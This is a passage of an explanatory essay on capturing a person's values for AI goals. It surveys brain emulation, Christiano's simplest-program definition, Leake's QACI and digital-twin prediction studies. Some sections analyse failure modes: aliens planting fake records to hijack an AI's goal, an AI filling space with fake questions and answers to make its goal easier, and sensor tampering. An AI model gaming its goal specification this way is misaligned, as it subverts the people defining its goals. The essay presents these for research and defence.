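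1. Something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them steer, another sets walking speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, carry out the command.

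The team set some of the links between brain and body by hand, including how sharply the simulated fly turns for a given amount of activity in the steering neurons. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and about 15,000 more in its nerve cord that turn those commands into leg movements. Eon's model had no nerve cord. Its visual system was running, but Eon Systems calls that activity "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. The model also largely lacked learning and hormonal changes.

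*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the central objection that a short script could have made the same body groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk forward, and the video would have looked much the same. The brain model may have been doing something interesting, but the video can't show whether it was. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. The essay answers that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

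One way to test the objection would be to scramble the fly's connections at random and run the demonstration again. If the fly still foraged and groomed normally, the original wiring couldn't have been responsible. Value recovery would require a further comparison between two flies of the same sex and species that had learned different things. A model that behaved identically with either fly's wiring would have captured only what the two had in common.

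Newer data may supply the missing nerve cord. A connectome of a male fly includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, and has about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). By September 2026, people were posting videos of this connectome playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the projects didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song and made little use of its visual input. In other projects, a separate program on top of the connectome did the learning, or the developers changed the connection strengths until the simulated fly succeeded, which replaced whatever the original fly had stored in them.

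### Mouse and human tissue

The MICrONS project, published in 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of one male mouse's visual cortex. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons. Software detected 523 million synapses in it, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Before scanning the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons for roughly two hours. The project cost about $100 million and covered 0.2% of the mouse's brain.

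Unlike the fly models, the combined data include both the connections and the activity of one particular mouse's cells. But two hours of activity in the visual cortex shows how those cells behaved at the time, and doesn't identify a memory. The best-known running model of this area, which Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, has about 52,000 neurons. Its connections are based on statistics from many experiments, so it doesn't represent any one mouse.

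The largest human sample at this resolution is a cubic millimetre of a woman's temporal cortex, less than a millionth of her brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully proofread 104 of them by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The images show details of her cells and synapses, but not what any of the cells represented to her. Most of the cells that these neurons connected to are outside the sample.

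Lu and colleagues' simulation of 86 billion neurons was also based on one person, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng, who led the project at Fudan University. His MRI scan determined how densely the model's regions connected to each other. The team guessed the connections between individual neurons and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model's activity correlated moderately with scans of Feng's brain. The model may have captured something about the layout of his brain, but an MRI scan couldn't show the wiring that would hold his memories.

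None of these projects recovered a learned memory from a scan. Their results so far concern wiring, innate behaviour and cell activity. A copy of Joan would need all three, but it could have them and still have forgotten everything she cared about.

### When could anyone scan a person?

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a complete mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The leader of the *State of Brain Emulation* project, writing for Asimov Press, now thinks the mapping could take five years and cost $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. He expects a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse brain emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens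 of billions.

He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the 2090s. His projected cost also assumes that technology gets cheaper. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because modelers will have to combine data from many animals or people to fill the gaps in each one's data.

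Eon is far more optimistic. It plans to emulate a mouse brain by about 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned one thirtieth of a mouse brain by then.

The 2026 memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, before human brain emulation. More capable AI could then take over the proofreading and design better experiments, but it couldn't make chemicals soak into tissue or neurons grow much faster. The neurons for studying update rules take one to three months to mature. Mouse trials would follow, and then the human scan, which would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers to finish in a year. The whole sequence might take six months with enough money and no failures, but according to the memo it could easily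 take more than a year.

These forecasts differ mainly over how much AI would help. The Asimov Press essay doubts that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, while the memo assumes that nearly every step without a physical limit would become fast. If the memo is right about both AI and the laboratory work, human emulation would come after human-level AI but might arrive well before the late 2040s. Neither estimate includes proving that an emulation stays the same person over time. Checking that a simulated Joan still keeps her promise after five years of new experience could take a long time.

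The memo also asks whether spending money now would help. It estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months afterwards, since better AI would soon redo most of the work. In the memo's most favourable case, governments pause AI development to wait for emulation, and the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If emulation takes T months and early spending saves Δ months, the chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

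h × Δ × e^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is at most 0.9%, which it reaches when h is 1/12. The memo concludes that $100 million is probably too much to spend on this, but $10 million might be worth it.

That calculation is about speed, but there are other reasons to invest. The Asimov Press essay expresses hope that emulations will help researchers test treatments and understand how brains work, which would be useful whichever technology came first. The memo also doesn't cover later uses of emulation, such as recording what people valued.

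The subject's death may be an earlier deadline for value recovery. Fixed tissue can be stored for years until better microscopes are available, so Joan's brain could in principle be scanned later, but only if the people who preserve it keep the right molecules intact. Experiments on trained flies, fish and mice could show which molecules those are. If the results come after Joan's brain has been badly preserved, they will help only other people.

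## Defining a person mathematically without scanning them

It may be decades before engineers can scan a brain like Joan's in enough detail, but in 2012 Christiano proposed a way to define a person from much less data. Somebody records a limited amount of data from Joan, such as brain images, or everything she reads and types in a closed room. (Bostrom calls the closed-room version "the crypt".) The simulated Joan is defined as the simplest program that accounts for the record. This definition is exact even if nobody finds the program.

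This definition is exact, but it works only if the simplest program behaves like Joan in situations the record doesn't cover.

### The shortest account of a record

"Simplest" gets its meaning from the universal prior, a way of weighting all the programs that could explain some data. Write each program p as a string of 0s and 1s, and let ℓ(p) be its length in bits. Its weight is

w(p) = 2^(−ℓ(p))

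Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. If no program in the language is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

A strict version of the definition keeps only the programs whose output is exactly the record. Brains and instruments are noisy, though, so it is more practical to let programs make probabilistic predictions. Let D be the record, and let P(D | p) be the probability that program p gives to it. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting weight:

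weight after seeing D ∝ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × P(D | p)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program with the largest weight is also the one with the smallest total

L(p) = ℓ(p) + log₂(1 / P(D | p))

The first term is the program's length, and the second measures how badly the program predicted the record. If the program gave a recorded event a probability of 1/8, that event adds three bits to the second term. The program with the smallest total is H, the mathematical Joan.

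A program could predict the record perfectly by containing a copy of it, but it would be as long as the record and would predict nothing else. A shorter program has to exploit regularities in the record. The hope is that most regularities in what Joan types come from Joan, so that the shortest program contains something that works like her.

Nobody could be certain of having found H. A search might turn up a good candidate while some shorter program is still running, and there is no general way to tell whether that program will eventually print the record. The lengths also depend on the programming language, though changing it alters them by at most the length of a translator, which might be thousands of bits. That is small compared with a record of billions of bits, but a single memory may take fewer bits than that to encode.

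### What a predictor would learn first

No one has run such a search on a person, but we can use simple arithmetic to estimate the order in which facts about Joan would enter the program. Suppose a recorder captures the 15,000 words she speaks or types each day for ten years, along with what she sees and hears.

A program without any knowledge of language needs log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, to specify each character from 27 possibilities (26 letters and a space). A program that predicts English as well as a fluent reader needs only about one bit, which saves 3.75 bits per character. Mollica and Piantadosi put the knowledge of English at 12.5 million bits, so including it makes the total shorter after 3.3 million characters. That is about 560,000 words, or 37 days of data from Joan. Including common words would make the total shorter after much less text.

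General facts about people would also enter the program early. People get tired, misremember things, love their parents and resent being cheated. Rules like these help predict nearly every conversation, so they can be long and still reduce the total length. If a short psychological rule predicts Joan's words as well as a detailed neural circuit does, the program will contain the rule.

Next come the facts that apply to Joan alone, such as her job, her friends, the river and the way she argues. The record limits how many of these the program can contain. Once it knows English, about one bit per character remains to be explained:

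15,000 words × 3,650 days × 6 characters × 1 bit ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ bits

Her words can't provide more than 330 million bits of information about her, however clever the analysis. The program can work out many of the memories she forms during the ten years from what she saw and heard, so few of those bits are needed for them. But if Landauer's estimate is right, she already had perhaps a billion bits of memories when the ten years began, and 330 million bits can't determine them all. Many of the 330 million will also be taken up by everyday details, such as which bus was late.

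Finer anatomy comes last, when the program's remaining errors are in predicting details such as the length of Joan's pauses, her slips of the tongue, and how a bad night affects her patience. The exact state of her hormones or synapses might explain some of these errors, but describing it takes many bits, and each better prediction saves only a fraction of a bit.

With brain images, the program would acquire details about Joan in a different order. The folds of her cortex and the layout of her blood vessels affect every functional MRI image, so the program would include them early, probably long before anything about her father. In general, the program first acquires the details that save the most bits relative to their length, which depends on the recording method as well as on Joan.

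The definition can also include other people's records. The program then has to describe human beings in general only once, and more of Joan's data can go towards distinguishing her from everyone else.

### When a memory is worth including

Two programs both include Joan's goal of protecting the river. One also includes the promise to her father, which makes it 100 bits longer. The promise is worth including if it improves predictions enough to save more than 100 bits. The probabilities in this table are invented.

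| What the record shows | Probability without the promise | Probability with it | Bits saved each time | Occasions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan makes her monthly payment | 99% | 99% | 0 | No number is enough |
| Joan refuses to switch to a dirtier river | 50% | 97% | 0.96 | 105 |
| Joan says "I promised my father" | 1 in 2²⁵ | 1 in 2⁵ | 20 | 6 |

The saving is log₂ of the ratio of the second probability to the first. For the refusals, this is log₂(0.97/0.50), or about 0.96 bits. Few people receive 105 such suggestions in a lifetime.

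Speech is far more informative. Six mentions of the promise save 120 bits, which is 20 more than the longer program's extra length, so its weight is about a million times that of the program without the promise. After only four mentions, its weight would be about a million times smaller than the other program's.

A third program might beat both. It replaces the promise with a rule that Joan sometimes remarks that she promised her father. Such a rule might take 60 bits instead of 100 and predict the remarks equally well. The Joan defined by this program would mention the promise in the right tone of voice but still agree to the dirtier river. Only the refusals count against the program, and at 0.96 bits each, it takes 42 of them to make up the 40-bit difference. A richer record would help, because a real promise affects many things, including what Joan feels guilty about and which stories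 she tells about her father. A program that contains the promise can predict all of these from it, while the imitation needs a separate rule for each.

Including a memory that never affects the record doesn't help the program account for that record. Suppose Joan sometimes wishes she had never made the promise, but has never said so or acted on it, and the thought didn't occur to her during any brain imaging. As with the diary, a woman without the regret could have left an identical record. Leaving out the regret makes the program shorter, so the program will probably leave it out. If two alternative memories would add the same length to the program, such as her father asking at the river or asking in hospital, the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

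*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) discusses the related difficulty of deciding what to leave out of a model of a person. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But people's empathy depends partly on knowing what hunger is like, so there is also a reason to include it. Every such decision is a hidden judgement about which parts of a person matter to ethics. In Christiano's definition, the shortest program determines what is included, so nobody makes the decision directly. Somebody still chooses when to record, though, and if the recorder runs only after lunch, the data will contain little about how hunger affects Joan.

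### Ways to fit the record and miss the person

The shortest explanation of even a long and varied record may not be a model of Joan. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best account of a person's behaviour may be that description. A program could run the laws of physics from the beginning of time and read off what the recorder wrote. It would also need to locate the recorder, but picking out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe takes only about 326 bits, compared with billions for Joan's memories.

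This program has Joan in it, as it has everyone else. The trouble starts when somebody wants to give H a new question. A model of Joan alone would have a place for inputs, but in the simulated universe her inputs come from her surroundings, and the new question never appears there. The program doesn't determine what to change so that she hears it. (If physics involves real chance, the universe program must also account for the accidents that made Joan who she is, and it loses much of its advantage.)

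A program may also model the instrument that made the record. If Joan's microphone failed in the ninth year, the best program would predict silence from then on, and the simulated Joan would say nothing in any later situation. Engineers could delete a year of silence, but subtler faults are harder to notice. Even without faults, a program that explains brain images must describe the scanner as well as the brain.

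Separating the two is itself an unsolved problem. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who explain sensor readings from a simple grid world and realise that a "glider", a moving pattern of five cells, causes some of them. A person can pick out the glider by examining a simple explanation, but it isn't clear that a method relying on human understanding would work for models with trillions of parameters. The research centre wants a precise, automatic method that finds the glider in new data, and ultimately one that distinguishes readings caused by real, safe humans from readings caused by tampering.

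Even if the program does model Joan, it might fit everything she did in ten years and still go wrong afterwards. Preferring simple programs helps, because a rule like "Joan keeps her promises" covers new cases that a list of past behaviour doesn't. But it can also mislead. If Joan would break a promise to someone who had lied to her, but nobody lied to her during the recording, the shortest program will leave out the exception. Christiano also wanted to know what the subject would conclude with vast computing power and as much time as she liked, and no person's record contains an example of that.

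The strangest danger is that the shortest program may contain other intelligent beings who want to influence the answer. Christiano's 2011 essay considers a subject whom someone with far greater resources is simulating. The simulator could predict what the subject will say, and could alter her surroundings so that the experiment gives a result of the simulator's choosing. The argument that this could happen in the universal prior goes roughly as follows:

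1. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of those beings realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They work out what Joan's record would contain and write out a copy of it, in a place that takes very few bits to describe.
4. At the end of the copy, where Joan's answers to new questions should go, they write answers that suit themselves.

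The program "run that universe and read that place" then fits the record perfectly. Suppose their universe is as simple as ours, their chosen place takes 50 bits to describe, and Joan is one of a million people whose records are worth copying, so picking her out takes another 20 bits. This program needs 70 bits beyond the laws of physics, while one that points to Joan's actual recorder needs 326, so the first gets 2²⁵⁶ times the weight.

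Each step is open to doubt. Nobody knows whether such beings would exist, care about our decisions or be able to reproduce Joan's record without error, and the numbers are made up. But the argument doesn't need many universes like this, because one short program is enough. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take it. In *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake calls this kind of malign prior a strong crux of designing goals for AI.

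One possible remedy is to penalise slow programs, for example by adding log₂ of the running time to their length. Simulating a universe for 10¹²⁰ steps would then add 399 bits, while running a detailed emulation of Joan for ten years at 10¹⁹ operations a second would add 91. The difference of about 300 bits could favour the emulation if the two programs are close in length, but it would be negligible if the description of Joan's brain is billions of bits longer. A much harsher penalty might exclude accurate emulations as well.

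Joan might also distort the record herself by behaving better than usual if she knows that it will determine an AI's goals. Christiano includes a more theoretical version, in which the subject reasons about the people trying to model her and shapes her output accordingly. He thought that changing the measure of complexity might solve some of these problems, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

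A perfect definition could still be useless to an AI. One critic of the 2012 proposal suggested replacing Joan's brain data with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the data that can't feasibly be used to recover it. The definition would start with an exhaustive search for the data that match the hash, then proceed as before. It would pick out the same H, and people would still know that H disapproves of torture because they know where the data came from, but the AI couldn't learn this from the formula. Christiano replied that the AI needn't model people from scratch, since it could watch them or ask them. The critic doubted that it would know what to ask. Christiano later described the closed-room definition as mostly superseded and said the room had never really been necessary.

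### Pointing at the person

In 2022, Leake proposed a different kind of definition, the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"). It uses data to locate the subject in the world and makes no attempt to reconstruct her from them. With Joan as the subject, it would work like this:

1. Before the AI starts, a program fills a large file with random data and shows it to Joan. In one of Leake's examples, the file is a gigabyte. Leake calls it the question, although it doesn't ask anything.
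2. Joan has a day to respond and saves a second file, the answer.
3. The AI starts, with a goal that depends on what Joan would have answered if the first file had contained something else, such as a request for a good utility function, with spaces added to bring it up to a gigabyte.
4. The AI estimates that answer as well as it can and acts on its estimate.

Leake and Persson turned this into mathematics in 2023. They consider all the universes that a computer could simulate, and search each one for the random file. Let ω be the complete state of a universe at one moment, q the random file and q′ the replacement. The search looks for two programs, f and g, such that

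f(ω) = (q, τ) and g(q′, τ) = ω′

The first program splits the world into the file and everything else, called τ. The second combines τ with the new file to produce the altered world ω′.

The state of a toy world might be the eight digits 01101011, with the last four as the file. The function f separates the file, 1011, from everything else, 0110. To ask the question 0001, g puts it where the file was, which gives 01100001. The toy world then runs forward from this new state under its own laws until an answer appears.

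In a real universe there would be many candidate pairs. Leake and Persson give more weight to a pair if its programs are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original. They also favour the world-states closest in time to where the search begins, so that nobody can take over the search by planting copies of the file later.

The file is long and random so that it can serve as an address. A program that already contained the file could "find" it in the shape of a cloud, but that program would be at least eight billion bits long. A program that reads the file from Joan's computer only has to describe where the machine is and how it stores data, which should take far fewer bits. A gigabyte of well-known text wouldn't work as an address because copies of it are all over the world.

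The search for the answer is similar, but it starts from the altered world and covers that world's future. The answer must come with a signature, computed from the answer and the new question by a function chosen to require a lot of computation. This is meant to stop a program from treating some convenient pattern as Joan's reply, because the program would have to do that computation itself. The answer is a formula that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1. It can also refer to another question, so one Joan can leave notes for another who starts the same day afresh.

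In the earlier definition, a program that simulated the whole universe was a poor model of Joan because nobody could ask it a new question. In QACI, Leake and Persson simulate the whole universe on purpose and use f and g to change the question.

This also handles memories that never appear in a record. The weighting doesn't penalise τ for being large, and τ includes Joan's whole brain. If she secretly regrets her promise, the Joan who reads the new question regrets it too. The random file holds no information about her, so nobody has to decide which moments of her life to record. The new situation is also fairly ordinary, since she is in the same room on the same day with a different file on her screen.

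The goal also avoids some difficult definitions. To make an AI produce diamonds, somebody would have to define "diamond" in a way that still works whatever the AI discovers about physics. According to a discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a piece of data causally connected to a human is easier to define. In exchange, the human gets the power to decide what the AI does, which is intended.

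### Where QACI could go wrong

The search might find the wrong thing. In *QACI*, a post on locating data, Leake distinguishes naive errors from adversarial ones. In a naive error, the replacement produces garbage. For example, f and g might find a backup of the file on Joan's disk and change that instead. Her screen would still show random characters, so her answer would have nothing to do with the new question.

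In an adversarial error, someone plants a false location. Distant aliens might do it, or the AI might fill space with fake questions and answers to make its goal easier to achieve. To guard against this, Leake requires the question to come before the answer, and the answer before the first copy of the AI, so that nothing the AI does later can count. Leake and Persson add two large sets of data about Joan's surroundings, one from before the question and one from after it, to help identify the right moment. But beings who can reproduce Joan's record in another universe could presumably reproduce these too, along with the correct order of events. Leake has said the safeguards might not stop them.

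The effect of a few bad locations depends on how the AI combines them. Suppose 95% of the weight falls on the real Joan, who scores action A at 0.81 and action B at 0.80, while the other 5% falls on impostors who score A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are

A: 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.77
B: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81

The AI picks B, so the impostors get their way with only 5% of the weight. A critic proposed choosing one location at random and obeying it completely, which would give the real Joan a 95% chance of deciding. In this example averaging is safer, because she loses only 0.01, while random choice gives the impostors a 5% chance of complete control. Averaging could do more damage when Joan is nearly indifferent among a huge number of actions, some of which serve the impostors in ways she hasn't thought about. Leake and Persson mention a bargaining rule that might reduce the impostors'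 leverage, but they don't settle on it.

It may also be unclear what it means to change only the file. According to *Why are counterfactuals elusive*, the physical version of a hypothetical change is often under-determined, and sometimes no physical change corresponds to what the person had in mind. Joan's computer may hold a log of the random data, and her colleague may have seen the data over her shoulder. If only the file changed, the log would contradict the screen, and it would be strange to ask her an important question in such a world. Leake suggests generating the file from quantum randomness. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is then a branch of the universe in which the random process produces exactly the new question and nothing is inconsistent.

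Joan's day would be less ordinary than it first appears. She would still know that a gigabyte of random data almost never forms a polite request in English, and Leake wants the subject to understand the scheme beforehand. She would therefore realise at once that she was in the hypothetical case and that an AI was going to act on her answer.

The formulas she can give as answers are also technically limited. If her formula may refer to QACI's result, she could answer with one minus that result, which is consistent only if the result is exactly one half. Slightly more elaborate formulas have no consistent result. A critic concluded that the language for answers has to be weaker than the language that defines QACI, which complicates the plan of letting one answer call for another.

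Even if the definition is right, the AI has to act before it knows what Joan would say. Leake hopes it would reason that she probably dislikes destruction, and be careful in the meantime. Some critics doubted it would be careful enough. Another worry was that it might be too cautious to ever act. The plan also assumes that engineers can build an AI that pursues a mathematically defined goal, which several critics considered the harder problem.

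To improve its estimate, the AI would need to know a lot about Joan, and in one of Leake's stories it learns this by scanning the subject's brain. QACI's definition doesn't include a scan, but someone may still have to do one. The AI would then have to choose the level of detail, and a poor choice would make its estimate worse but wouldn't change what it was trying to estimate. If an engineer built a poor emulation and defined Joan as that emulation, there would be no separate definition of Joan to correct it against.

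Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that Leake co-founded, named QACI as its foremost research agenda in its founding announcement. Leake also started an index, *The QACI alignment plan*, and promised to keep it updated. Leake has mentioned a simpler "QACI 2" that would drop the random file and locate the subject as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer. In March 2026, Orthogonal's donation page still described QACI as its foremost agenda, and Leake's online profile still listed the job of head of research. But the donation page repeats the founding announcement almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that anyone is still working on the idea.

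## Copying a person from their behaviour and recordings

Christiano's definition picks out the best program for Joan's record, but nobody can search for it. Engineers can already build something cruder by giving a trained neural network a record of a person and having it predict what that person will say or do. No part of such a model represents any of the person's neurons.

This may be less of a handicap than it sounds. A close friend can guess what Joan will order in a restaurant, or how she will vote, without knowing anything about her neurons. A model far simpler than a brain can roughly predict most of what anyone does. If we only want Joan's answers to questions, simulating 86 billion neurons could be a very roundabout way to get them.

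But Joan's values matter most in situations where nobody has seen her act, such as an offer to switch to the dirtier river. The result of long thought is also harder to predict. Recognising familiar patterns may be enough to predict what she will say after a minute, but to predict a plan that takes her two weeks, a model would probably have to do some planning of its own. It might guess her aims and then work out how to achieve them. If it plans well but guesses her aims badly, it will produce competent plans for something she doesn't want. Ordinary tests might not reveal this, because different aims often lead to the same actions. The danger is in fairly good models, because a very accurate model would be safe and nobody would rely on a very poor one.

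### A thousand interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built models of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script by sociologists that covered their life story and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

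The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money, then repeated all of it two weeks later. The simulations predicted 69% of the survey answers, while the participants repeated 81% of their own. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves.

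That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers anyone could have guessed. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 survey questions that resembled questions in the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
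| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on the scale used for the well-known 85% result. That strategy falls about 20 points short of people's own consistency, and the interview makes up 10 of those points. Adding the survey answers raises the gain to 13.5 points, whereas demographics alone add only one.

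Some of this is simple retrieval. The transcripts contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and evidence the model can reason from for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A rough outline of someone's life seems to be enough for most of these questions. A simulated Joan could therefore score almost as well if every mention of her promise were deleted from her transcript.

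The simulations did worse on the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview simulations missed people's choices by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Adding survey answers didn't help, and the simulated players tended to choose what would earn them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show which values people express without showing how those values affect what they do when money is at stake. This is a serious gap for value recovery, because part of Joan's commitment to the river is going without holidays to pay for it.

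### Twins that resemble the average

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model given detailed data about one person. Olivier Toubia and colleagues created a public dataset for building digital twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared the same people with their twins in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

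They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Correlation measures, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
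| Nothing, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The two highest accuracies don't differ significantly, so adding hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money to the demographic facts improved accuracy by almost nothing, though it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still wrong by one point.

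On average, the full twins' answers were also closer to the demographic models' answers than to those of the people they were meant to copy. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Some errors were systematic. The twins were more likely than their originals to agree that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfortable with algorithms that make hiring decisions. They were also worse at predicting people when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, so a twin of Fred might well deny having any grudge against Steve.

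These tendencies probably come from the underlying language model. If so, an AI that took a twin's answers as the subject's values would partly be following the values of whoever trained that model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) gives one likely reason. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. The second stage made models behave less like people in psychology experiments, across model families and sizes. Giving the models information about individual participants did not improve predictions of those participants' behaviour.

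### Separating the person from the question

A model can score well by learning how people usually answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure how much it knows beyond that by dividing each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's view of this question + noise

Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they feel bound by a promise to someone who has died. The average is 50. Joan tends to answer 4 points above average on everything, and her view of promises adds 30. She is tired that day, which takes off 2, so she answers 82. A model that knows how people like her use rating scales might get the 4 points right, but recovering her values requires getting the 30 points right.

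Ahn and colleagues measure how much of the personal part a model captures. They subtract the average human answer to each question from both the model's predictions and the real answers, then calculate the squared correlation between the remainders. Perfect predictions would score 100%. The models scored between 1.8% and 10.8% across four datasets. In all four, a rule that predicted other people's average answer was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

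That rule has an unfair advantage, because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the language models weren't given. It can't be used for a dilemma that only Joan faces, because there are no other answers to average. The comparison still shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a model has captured anything about an individual. Ahn and colleagues found that only six of 52 studies applying such simulations compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six included this rule as a baseline.

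Low scores might just mean that people answer erratically. To check, the researchers used 49 questions that Toubia and colleagues had asked the same people twice, about four weeks apart. Variation between people in how they answered a question divided up as follows:

| Part of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The person's general tendency | 6.4% |
| The person's view of the particular question | 54.8% |
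| Noise | 38.8% |

More than half of the variation was therefore stable and specific to the question. The twins captured about a tenth of that part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of it.

A simpler check is to give each person's predictions to somebody else. This leaves the averages and the spread unchanged, so a model with no information about individuals would score the same afterwards. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the twins from the 19 studies, and the score fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The twins therefore did contain information specific to the person each one copied, but only a little.

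Better use of the same data would help somewhat. An ordinary statistical model, trained on other participants to predict each answer from their records, scored 9.0%, while the twins scored 4.44%. The language model evidently failed to use some of the information in the records. But even 9% leaves most of the stable variation unexplained, so the records may not contain enough information.

Training a model on people's answers can make the simulated population look more realistic while making the simulated individuals less accurate. In the 19 studies, this training increased the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the variation they captured in people's views of particular questions fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. In a wider comparison, *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly reports that general-purpose models did better at predicting individuals, while models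 trained on behaviour were strong at matching the distribution of answers across a population.

### Questions near the data and far from it

At least one twin study has found stronger results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that has run for 41 years. They hid the answers to 183 questions and had language models predict them from up to several hundred of the person's other answers. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in the 19 new studies. The models predicted better from a person's raw answers than from a written summary of them.

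The most likely explanation is that the hidden questions came from the same survey as the data. Knowing someone's answers about their job and family makes many of their other answers about work and home life easier to guess. The participants in the American studies, however, faced new tasks, some of which had little to do with the data their twins had.

Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within one group of twins. On ten questions about government policy, the twins captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation that came from people's views of particular questions. On 29 questions about other topics, they captured 0.4 points, although people's views on those questions were about as stable. The researchers can't tell whether the twins' data lacked the relevant information or the language model failed to use it.

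Even demographic and personality data may not help a model simulate a person. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing this data from the descriptions given to three language models had no consistent effect on how well the models simulated people changing their minds.

A twin of Joan would probably predict her answer about the dirtier river quite well if she had talked about her father in the interview. It would have much less information for predicting whether she would break her promise to pay for her child's medical treatment, which she has never discussed with anyone. The evidence so far supports the worry about unfamiliar situations, at least for current models.

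A twin's information about the shared human design includes no anatomy and comes from the language model, which has learned from text how people generally talk and behave. The subject's memories and goals have to come from the record, which is tiny. At about one bit per character and six characters per word, a 6,491-word interview contains roughly 39,000 bits. Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers is about 25,000 times larger. Recordings of everyday life would contain far more than an interview, and Park and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a record of someone's computer use can accurately predict their later behaviour.

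### Centaur

Unlike twins, which start with data about one person, Centaur starts with data about many people. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2025, further trained the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, these contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants. The model became better at predicting the behaviour of people it hadn't trained on, including in new kinds of tasks.

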